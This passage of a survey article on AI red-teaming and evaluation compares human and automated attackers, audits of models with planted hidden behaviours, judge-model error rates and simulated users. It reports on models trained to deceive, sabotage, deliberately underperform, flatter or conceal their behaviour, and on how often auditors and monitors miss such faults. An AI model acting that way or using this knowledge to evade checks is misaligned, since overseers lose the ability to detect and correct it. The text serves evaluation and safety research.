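In an appendix, Nasr and colleagues explain why no single number fairly compares human and automated attackers. Participants in an open competition range from experts to beginners, so an average over all submissions can make people look weaker than they are. Against GPT-5 Mini with one defence, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded, but the participants as a group still found a successful attack. Comparing attackers by number of attempts is also unfair, because a program can make hundreds while a person writes a few.

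Success rates per submission can be unstable. In the competition, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded with a filter called PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference more likely comes from who took part in each challenge and how practised they were. The scoring rules also rewarded short attacks, which gave participants a reason to keep submitting riskier, shorter versions after they had succeeded.

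Nasr and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that testers couldn't yet rely on automated methods alone. Their automated search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks. Newer models may well do better, but comparing a crowd of human attackers with a program would still be a problem.

### When automation did better

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found the reverse. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 players on Crucible, a website of security puzzles, such as making a model reveal a secret. Players who used automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for players who worked only by hand. Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, although some of these rates come from only one or two players who used automation. The website checks each solution with a signed token, so the results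 don't depend on an AI judge.

However, the study compares people who used programs with people who didn't, and doesn't test autonomous attackers. "Automated" here means that a player used a program to send messages. Of the 347 cases with automation, 187 also included sessions in which the player worked by hand.

Automated sessions also involved far more attempts than manual ones, averaging 472.5 against 8.0. Only about 2% of all attempts on the website succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, a session of eight attempts would have a 15% chance of at least one success, and a session of 472 would almost always have one. Real puzzles varied widely in difficulty, but the number of attempts alone could produce a large advantage.

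The way Mulla and colleagues sorted sessions adds to the problem. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so a player who gave up after three messages counted as a manual failure.

Players also chose whether to automate, which could bias the result in either direction. Someone who can solve a puzzle by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program, so many easy successes end up in the manual group. But players who write programs are probably more skilled and persistent than those who don't. A fair test would assign players to a method at random.

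Two sessions show the strengths of automated and manual attacks. In one, a program sent 613 unsuccessful variations of a database query before the 614th revealed the secret. Few people would have kept going that long. In the other, a player working by hand solved a puzzle on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a game. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise promising approaches and programs test variations of them.

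This recommendation is compatible with the competition results, which showed that many people can find attacks that one automated search misses. The Crucible data suggest that people do better when they use a program to make many more attempts. Neither study shows how a skilled tester would compare with an autonomous attacker that costs the same.

### People as judges in the FERRET study

*FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) also reports a human study, but its participants labelled conversations rather than attacking the model. FERRET is an automated attacker from Meta that writes its own opening messages and continues each conversation for three exchanges, using text and images. The human labels can show whether its successes were real, but not whether human attackers would have found more failures.

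The labels show a problem with comparing attackers. The table gives the share of FERRET's conversations with Llama 4 Maverick that counted as violations.

| Version of FERRET | Automated judge | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 13.7% | 6.0% |
| Three exchanges | 21.7% | 27.4% |

Going from one message to three exchanges raised the success rate by a factor of 1.6 when the automated judge labelled the results, and by a factor of 4.6 when people did. The judge seems to have flagged too many single replies and too few conversations, which would make single-turn attackers look better than they are compared with multi-turn ones. The exact human ratio is uncertain because it comes from samples of 250 single messages and 1,000 conversations, with one person labelling each. Mehrabi and colleagues say that the human labels agree with their automated results, but the two agree on the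 direction of the effect and not on its size.

FERRET also shows why an attacker can have a higher success rate and still miss as many failures. It learns from examples of its earlier attempts, and its success rate rose from 21.7% to 33.0% when Mehrabi and colleagues gave it only successful examples instead of a random mixture. But FERRET chooses its own openings, so the extra successes could be close copies of earlier ones. On all three models in the main experiment, the attacker with the most diverse attacks, FLIRT, had the lowest success rate.

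### Which failures each attacker tends to find

Scripts are good at finding known failures that have returned and weaknesses that many models share. Adaptive programs can also find failures that appear only after many variations, especially if partial successes can guide the search. It is less clear that they invent new strategies. Nasr and colleagues reviewed the attacks their search had produced and found a wide range of formats, languages and disguises, but noticed no completely new strategy.

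People can more easily work out how a particular defence behaves and adapt to it. Red teamers in the study by Li and colleagues reported that, against the RR and LAT defences, one refusal could spoil the rest of the conversation, so some worked more slowly and started again from an earlier point. They also found that a tactic that worked well against one defence could be nearly useless against another. In some categories, such as harassment and bullying, the automated attacks struggled more than people did.

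Human attackers are limited by time and subject knowledge. Li and colleagues also tested a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The red teamers had no technical background in biology and struggled to recover the knowledge within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit. Their success rate was still 25.6 points higher than that of the six programs combined, but lower than their own rate on HarmBench.

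These comparisons provide little evidence about failures that appear late in a conversation. EvoFlint stopped after ten exchanges and FERRET after three. The 537 successful human conversations that Li and colleagues released contain an average of 5.4 user messages. Attackers that all stop this early will miss the same late failures, and their agreement will look like evidence of safety. Evaluation awareness may also mislead both human and automated attackers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

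A high ASR also doesn't show that the failures matter in deployment, because ASR counts every benchmark request equally. EvoFlint's 35.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 combines 91% for cybercrime with 9% for illegal activities and 0% for chemical and biological harm. On GPT-5.4, EvoFlint's rate for chemical and biological harm was 47%. A developer worried mainly about that kind of harm would learn more from the difference between 0% and 47% than from the overall rates.

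The skill an attack requires also matters. Li and colleagues found that asking directly for the harmful content was among the tactics that worked against all the defences, and almost anyone can do that. A failure that appears only after 1,350 trial conversations is harder to discover, though others can copy the attack once someone publishes it. An attacker with a low ASR may therefore find the failures that the largest number of users could trigger.

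## Miss rates measured on planted failures and labelled transcripts

Comparing two attackers can show that one of them missed a failure, but it can't show how many failures both missed. A test that finds 30 failures has missed a quarter of them if the model has 40, and 90% if it has 300. The test report would look the same either way, so testers can measure a false-negative rate directly only where they already know which failures are present.

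Researchers can build a known fault into a model and see whether testers find it. This checks every step, from reaching the trigger to reporting the failure. Researchers can also have people label finished transcripts and compare the judge's labels with the human labels, which checks only the judge.

### Auditors that search for a planted fault

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have backdoors, which are behaviours that a specific trigger switches on, and found that the backdoors survived safety training. Later researchers tested fault-finding with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault and another looks for it without knowing what it is. In one such game, three of four human teams found the hidden goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). In another game, chat access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately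 underperformed.

A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, language models replaced the human auditors. An investigator agent played the game with the hidden goal and succeeded in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time. A larger pool should have done better, unless the agents kept making the same mistakes or the researchers lost correct answers when combining the findings.

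These percentages are little evidence of how well conversation tests work alone, because the agent also had interpretability tools, which read a model's internal calculations, and a tool for searching training data. Anthropic found that both were key to winning. It also developed the agent on the same game it used for the final test, so the results may not carry over to other models.

Anthropic's red-teaming agent is closer to the tests described so far. It holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel without being told what the fault is, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. That is a miss rate of 30%, but with only ten cases the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The result also depends on a person reading the many suspicious transcripts that the agent produces.

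Testers have an easier task when they know what to look for. A third Anthropic agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it, and most of the failures came from a few subtle or rare behaviours. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool for the same kind of job. Anthropic reports that Bloom separated the faulty model from the normal one for nine of ten behaviours, all except self-promotion. The faults in that experiment came from instructions in the system message, not training. Neither result measures how often a tester would think to look for the behaviour.

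Planted-fault studies should also include clean models, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging every model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour. With so few models, the results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

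### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench has far more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and invented citations on AI safety. They made four versions of each, or 56 models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents that described it. They then trained every model, in one of two ways, not to admit its behaviour. Without that training, the models taught from documents admitted it on about half of the test prompts.

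An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, could write system messages and hold conversations over many turns. After writing 25,000 tokens, or roughly 18,000 words, it had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers did 16 runs for each model and each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it named the behaviour |
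|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the agent's helper wrote | 51.6% |
| Batches of user messages that the model wrote itself | 53.2% |
| Batches of raw text that the model continued | 58.0% |

With chat alone, the agent missed the fault almost two times out of three, even with ten guesses. The best additional tool had the model continue up to 100 pieces of raw text at once, without any conversation and with at most 128 tokens of output for each. This kind of test can expose what a model learned in training, but it is unlikely to elicit a failure that needs a long conversation.

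For the Petri result, the researchers ran 106 standard scenarios three times on each model, which gave about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns. The investigator agent received summaries of the 50 that Petri's judge scored as most concerning or bizarre. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. The summaries thus lowered the success rate by distracting the agents from their own search.

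Results differed widely between faults, which the averages don't show. One model defers to users even when they are wrong, and Petri's summaries raised detection of this from 17 of 64 runs to 41. Another withholds information from users who might harm animals, and the summaries lowered detection of this from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's standard scenarios mostly give the model opportunities for serious sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours resemble. They also used the first version of Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and Meridian Labs now describes a default set of more than 170, so 30.9% isn't an estimate for the current tool.

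Kaur's calculation needs the probability that a test succeeds against a model with the fault, which detection rates like these provide. Even if the agent never raised a false alarm, a clean run with chat alone would multiply the odds that the model lacks such a fault by only 1/(1 − 0.355), or about 1.6. With the best tool, the factor would be 2.4. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools, so the factor would be 1.3.

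Repeating the audit may not help much. If every fault had a 35.5% chance of detection in each run, ten runs would find 99% of the faults. If the agent could find only the same 35.5% of faults every time, ten runs would still find 35.5%. The actual results fall between these two cases. With chat alone, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 94% of runs, but it succeeded in only one of 16 runs on one of the models that argue against regulating AI.

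### Faults that build up or wait for a trigger

Two of the 14 behaviours depend on accumulated context. One model becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on, and another gets increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. A tester can elicit a fault and still miss it, as happened with the peppy model. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

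Neither fault is a good substitute for a failure that starts at the 20th reply. By the paper's count, the training conversations had only two turns, and so did the conversations used to check whether each behaviour had taken hold. These checks don't establish that the behaviour keeps growing over a long conversation. None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours starts only at a set point in the conversation, so the benchmark gives no miss rate for delayed unsafe outputs. The overall rates from Anthropic's other studies don't separate early faults from late ones.

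In one planted failure, a hidden trigger makes the model give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, while it treats everyone else normally. A testing agent that could only chat with the model rarely found this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the agent could have the model write user messages, the model invented users who mentioned Anthropic, and the agent followed up on the clue. Detection then rose to 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training.

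To measure the miss rate for delayed failures, researchers would have to plant faults that start at different depths and confirm that each starts where intended. Suppose a planted fault affects 10% of replies from a certain point onwards, and an auditor holds ten conversations of 15 replies each. The auditor will almost certainly elicit the fault if it starts at the 5th reply, has a 65% chance if it starts at the 15th, and has no chance if it starts at the 16th. An average over these faults would hide the cut-off at 15 replies, so researchers should report detection separately for each starting point. They should also run the same audit on versions of the model without the fault to measure false alarms.

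### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Having the model write user messages worked because the model had learned its behaviour from material about such users. A weakness that nobody planted may leave no such trace. Raw text completion did best on models that had learned from documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs, but gave almost no advantage on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Some tools therefore partly detect how a fault was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that narrow retraining changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, which would make planted faults easier to find than natural ones.

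In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones, because all 56 models were trained not to admit their behaviour. When a chatbot stops suggesting a suicide hotline after many messages, the failure isn't hidden, but the tester has to hold a long enough conversation and notice the omission. Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative of real ones, and it isn't clear whether the miss rates are too high or too low for natural failures. They are more useful for comparing testing methods than for estimating how many natural failures a test misses.

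Some AuditBench models also had an unplanned fault: an error in the training data taught them to write the user's next message after finishing their own reply. This happened in about a fifth of 11,060 investigation transcripts, and nearly all the affected transcripts came from models with the same kind of concealment training. The researchers noticed the fault when they had a model scan the finished transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. An investigator that reported it would have received no credit, because only the planted behaviour counted. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

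### Scoring one reply or the whole conversation

When a tester misses a planted fault, researchers can't tell from the miss alone which step failed. They can test the judge separately on transcripts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, by comparing the human labels with the judge's. The judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe transcripts it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe transcripts it leaves unflagged.

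Both figures depend on how much of the conversation the judge reads. A reply-level judge labels one reply at a time, usually with the user's message before it. Its labels show where each failure occurred, which testers need to estimate how risk changes with conversation depth. But such a judge will miss the accumulated harm that Mishra and colleagues define, such as acceptable technical answers that together make up a prohibited procedure.

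A stricter threshold doesn't solve this problem because it makes the judge flag more harmless replies, and these errors add up over a conversation. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in 39% of safe conversations with fifty replies.

A conversation-level judge reads the whole transcript, so it can combine information from different messages. Mishra and colleagues tested three such judges on machine-written conversations with eight user messages each. All three judges almost perfectly separated the harmful conversations from harmless ones on the same topics. The researchers then tested two of the judges, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, on conversations between people and chatbots, each with three user messages.

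The performance measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, so it ranked about three in ten pairs the wrong way round. A judge that performs well on synthetic transcripts can therefore do badly on human ones. Qwen3Guard's score may be inflated, because the harmful conversations came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so a judge could have told them apart partly by style.

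A single label for a whole conversation doesn't show when the harm began. Testers can learn both whether harm occurred and when it began by having the judge read the conversation so far after every reply. Mishra and colleagues score such judges by turns to detection, the number of turns before the judge's running score reaches the level at which the system would intervene. This can't be measured for a judge that reads only finished transcripts.

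Detection times are of little use without the false-alarm rate, since a judge that flags every conversation immediately has the fastest possible time. Testers also need to know how many harmful conversations the judge never flagged. A judge that catches 10% of them, all at the second turn, has a faster average detection time than one that catches 90% at the fifth turn.

Reading the earlier conversation can also bias a judge. Salmani and Lewis describe a comparison between full-context and single-turn labels as "an initial check", but they don't report its result. If replies appeared to become less safe only when the judge saw the full context, this could mean either that earlier hostility had swayed the judge or that the judge had correctly recognised harm spread over the conversation. Human labels at several points in the conversation could distinguish between these explanations.

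Testers should measure a judge's sensitivity separately for short and long conversations, because it may change with length. In the FERRET study, the automated judge flagged more single replies than people did, but fewer conversations with three exchanges. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures in short conversations and 40% in long ones, with no false alarms. If 5% of conversations at each length are unsafe, the measured rate will be 4% for short conversations and 2% for long ones, so the long ones will look safer.

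### Agreement between judges

Human labels are expensive, so some testers use several judge models and check whether they agree. In *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) had three judges decide whether single replies from a small model met a stated requirement, such as a limit of three sentences. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the replies, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was between −0.05 and −0.11.

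The formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judges kept their overall rates of failing replies but made each decision at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. One judge failed 96.7% of the replies and another failed 90%. By chance, they would both fail 87.0% and both pass 0.3%, for an expected agreement of 87.3%. They actually agreed on 86.7%, so kappa was about −0.05.

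Khandelwal attributes the low kappa to the imbalance between failures and passes. The imbalance arose because the attacker kept reworking each prompt until the panel confirmed a failure. But an imbalance doesn't mean kappa has to be zero. Two of the judges passed three replies each, and if they had passed the same three, their kappa would have been 1.

The paper gives a total of 45 prompts, but its percentages are consistent with 30. If there were 30 replies, the percentages imply that no two judges passed the same one, so the high agreement came entirely from replies that both judges in a pair failed. The three judges gave only seven passes between them, which is too few to show whether they share a standard for difficult cases.

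In safety tests, the imbalance usually goes the other way, because most conversations are safe. Two judges that each flag a random 1% of conversations will agree on 98% of them but almost never flag the same one. It is more useful to take the conversations that at least one judge flags and measure the share that both flag. Even complete overlap wouldn't prove that the judges are right, because models can miss the same failures or raise the same false alarms. Finding failures that every judge misses requires comparison with trusted labels.

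### Correcting a failure rate for judge errors

Testers who know a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the failure rate it reports. The correction solves the formula for a judge's measured rate, with sensitivity as the TPR and 1 − specificity as the FPR:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 4% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. The corrected rate is 0.03/0.49, or about 6.1%. Out of 10,000 conversations, about 612 would be unsafe. The judge would catch 306 of them and wrongly flag 94 of the 9,388 safe ones, for a total of 400 flags.

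Small errors in specificity can greatly change the corrected failure rate. If testers estimated the 99% specificity from 200 safe transcripts, two of which the judge flagged, the 95% interval for the judge's false-alarm rate is about 0.1% to 3.6%. The corrected failure rate could then be from about 1% to 8%, even if they knew the sensitivity exactly. At a specificity of 96%, false alarms alone could account for every flag, and the corrected rate would be zero.

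Measuring sensitivity takes a lot of reading because the judge's misses are scattered among the transcripts it didn't flag. In the example, 306 of the 9,600 unflagged conversations are unsafe, so a person who reads a random 200 of the unflagged ones will find about six failures. Reading only the flagged transcripts takes less time, but the only errors it can reveal are false alarms.

The labelled transcripts also have to resemble the test transcripts. A team might measure a sensitivity of 50% on short conversations and apply it to long ones, where the judge catches only 20% of failures. With the same observed rate and specificity, the true rate would be 15.8%, more than twice the team's corrected estimate of 6.1%.

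The correction can't recover failures that the conversations never reached, because it estimates the share of unsafe conversations only among those the judge scored. If a model becomes unsafe at the 20th reply and every test stops at the 5th, the measured failure rate would be zero even with a perfect judge, and the correction wouldn't change it. Planting a fault at the 20th reply would reveal this gap, because the testers would know that the fault was there and that their tests had missed it.

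## Simulated users compared with real users

Many delayed failures occur when someone keeps talking to a chatbot about work, health or loneliness, with no attacker involved. To find these failures, testers need a model that behaves like that person. If the simulated user explains itself too clearly or leaves too soon, the failure may never occur.

### How testers build a simulated user

A simulated user is a language model given a written brief, usually in three parts. The persona describes who the user is and how he writes, the goal is what he wants, and the disclosure rule sets which facts he reveals and when. For example, a tester might describe a 58-year-old warehouse worker who types short messages without capitals and wants help with a letter to his landlord. He has stopped taking his medication, but mentions it only in his sixth message, or earlier if the chatbot asks how he is. Without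 the disclosure rule, the simulated user might mention the medication right away, and the test would not check how the chatbot handles a late warning sign.

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts what the simulated user should say (the goal) and how to say it (the persona) in separate blocks of the prompt. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to teenagers' mental-health problems, controls disclosure through an opening message and later checkpoints, written by clinicians, at which the simulated teenager brings in a fact or pursues an aim. The simulated user's brief also needs a rule for ending the conversation. In *ConvApparel* (2026), the prompt for a simulated clothes shopper lets the model buy something or leave at any point, and includes a note that real users tend to write short replies.

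The simplest check on realism is to show people a transcript and ask whether the user seems real. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can miss patterns across a whole set of conversations. For example, a polite, well-organised customer is plausible in a single transcript, so people reading it would not notice that a thousand simulated customers were all like that. A stricter check is to give people and simulators the same tasks, then compare how they behave, how often the tested model succeeds with each group and how each group rates the model.

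### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made all three comparisons in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves airline and shop customers by looking up and changing records. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people take that role, with three conversations for each of 165 tasks, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

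They combined the results into the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 compare simulated and real users' communication style, how much information they give and when, how they ask questions and express doubt, and how they react to errors. Each averages the scores of several measures. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H), which is 100 when the two are equal. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, calculated within groups of similarly difficult tasks. Eval is higher when the simulator's ratings of the agent are closer to people's.

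The table applies the formula for M and H to some of GPT-4o's habits as a customer.

| Share of user messages that | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| switch to a different request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. Separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, which is a practical ceiling. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

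The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching as high as 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an "easy mode", because simulators volunteer details and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. The agent did worse than the human baseline with four models trained to imitate people or simulate users, but the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

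Simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people only on whether the agent had completed the task. People also often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic scoring, which checks the final state of the records. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful.

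Asking the model to act more like a person didn't fix the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to real users' 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from real users' 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The people in this study were also playing customers from written instructions, and all lived in the United States. The index is also weak for safety work because it compares averages, while safety tests often depend on unusual users. A simulator could match the average share of angry messages without producing a single furious customer.

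### Which simulator, and which people

The choice of simulator can change a result even when the tested model stays the same. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who updated the simulator between two versions of a product could mistake a difference like this for an improvement in the product.

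The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rates with a simulated user were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost the same as the simulated average. Yet the calibration error was 11.7 points, because the simulated success rate was too low on some tasks and too high on others. Similar averages therefore don't show that a simulator finds the same failures as people.

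With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the calibration error was 20.3 points. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates for the two dialects were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Success rates did not differ statistically significantly between the countries.

People in the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated user had failed in all five runs. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers grouped tasks by those five runs, and a task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. Chance less easily explains the opposite error, in which people succeeded only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation.

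The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real users. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users, but only 24.5% of those with real users. Real users caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, for example by misunderstanding something or giving incomplete information. A product that handles confused users badly will therefore look better in a test that doesn't include them.

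### Missing friction in open conversation

Customer service is a narrow setting. Liu and colleagues built realsim, a framework for comparing simulated and real users, from 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 subject areas, 62 of them about mental health. Seven simulators pursued the same tasks as the original users. Realsim compares the two sets on eight dimensions:

- length;
- intent, or what each message asks for;
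- feedback to the chatbot;
- emotion;
- linguistic complexity;
- identity, meaning the personal facts a user reveals;
- knowledge of the subject;
- errors in writing.

Simulated users generally caused less friction than real ones. They tended to make fewer mistakes, supply more background, express more joy and give far more positive feedback. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while GPT-4o-mini, given a generic persona, wrote 418. GPT-5.2, given a persona suited to the task, wrote 2,102. Such personas also made the simulators less realistic in the personal facts they revealed.

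Some simulators also ended conversations early. Real users sent 7.0 messages on average, while Gemma 3 with a generic persona sent 4.3. Simulators had to send at least four messages and could send at most ten, so Gemma 3 with this persona usually stopped at or near the minimum.

UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closest to real users on most of realsim's measures. This comparison favours UserLM because its training data came from one of the two collections that supplied the test conversations. A UserLM model scored 62.0 on the index in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study, below most general-purpose models, so a simulator that is realistic in one setting may not be realistic in another.

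Real users also lose patience. Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe a Google study of shopping conversations in which participants talked to either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one, without knowing which. A simulator that relied on a prompt alone stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. Two others, one given real conversations as examples in its prompt and one trained on them, expressed noticeably more frustration, even though those conversations were all with the helpful assistant. A classifier could still identify nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial.

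Safety testers need simulated users that can adapt to the model being tested. A simulator based on conversations with an older model has to react plausibly when a newer one refuses more often, flatters the user or forgets what they said.

### Copying individual users

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu and colleagues try to make simulated users more like real ones by using 7,275 profiles extracted from people's conversations with GPT-4o. Each profile contains up to 15 writing instructions, most with examples from the person's messages, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation. Before simulating a conversation, the researchers removed any examples taken from it. A judge then compared 600 simulated conversations with the originals in five respects, and the match rate rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them.

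Technical knowledge, one of the five, matched about 93% of the time either way. The average match rate across the other four rose from about 7% to 33%, so about two-thirds of those comparisons still did not match. GPT-4o played the user, the agent and the judge, so people also need to confirm the result.

On τ-bench, the profiles lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks, although the rate rose with some simulators. In one failure that a careful simulator could miss, a simulated user with a terse profile told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed" without naming them, and the agent cancelled four instead of two.

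Zhu and colleagues also found that models exaggerate emotional instructions. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B produced stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o produced a plain statement that it was upset. The same instruction can therefore result in very different tests, depending on which model simulates the user.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides the strongest support for using simulated users in place of real ones. It used 909 human conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, with ratings of the assistant. When simulators had profiles of users' backgrounds and message styles, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. This supports using simulators to roughly compare assistants on similar tasks, but doesn't establish how often a rare failure occurs.

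### Simulated users in distress

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users who had a psychiatric vulnerability. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or coming to depend on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the 30 users through Petri. The 810 conversations lasted up to ten exchanges (a user message and a reply), with a median of eight.

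A judge scored every exchange from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The judge saw each exchange separately, so a long, hostile transcript could not have influenced its scores, as one might have in Salmani and Lewis's experiment. But it did see the user's latest message, and these messages may have become more extreme over time.

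The researchers also tested whether a bad reply leads to more bad replies. In around 500 conversations, they took the first reply that scored at least 7, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot scored about 0.4 points lower than in the unchanged conversations. This is direct evidence that earlier context affects later safety, though the effect was small. Part of the effect may have come through the simulated user, which also responded to the safer reply.

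Twenty-seven doctors checked a sample of 375 exchanges. They found the user's message broadly plausible or genuine-sounding in 80% of their ratings and clearly artificial in only 1%. The correlation between a doctor's safety rating and the judge's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The judge was thus about as consistent with the doctors as they were with each other, which is a low standard. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist.

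The doctors saw only single exchanges, so they couldn't tell whether a patient would behave this way over ten exchanges. A psychiatrist rated 270 whole conversations and agreed well with the judge (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), but he was one of the study's authors and had helped write the user profiles.

These simulated users were LLMs given a patient's biography and told to write messages likely to elicit a safety failure, so they were adversaries rather than ordinary patients. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims drew less concerning replies, so the patients' vulnerability also affected the results. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their result a "risk floor", but real users could encounter these failures less often because they aren't trying to make the chatbot fail.

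Other tests also rely on clinicians' impressions. Clinicians who read a small set of early conversations for the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) found the simulated users highly realistic. Their safety ratings were stricter than the judge's, but inconsistent. For *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians compared conversations without knowing which model had played the teenager, and the researchers chose GPT-5.6 Terra on that basis. The comparison shows which model was most convincing, but not how closely it resembles real teenagers. *SimAI* (2026) reports strong realism ratings from mental-health professionals and trainees, but acknowledges that these don't show that its simulated patients work as real ones do.

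Weilnhammer and colleagues did not compare their simulated users with transcripts from real patients. An experienced clinician can spot an implausible simulated patient, but judging conversations one at a time has the weakness that Liu and colleagues identified.

### What simulated users would hide in a safety test

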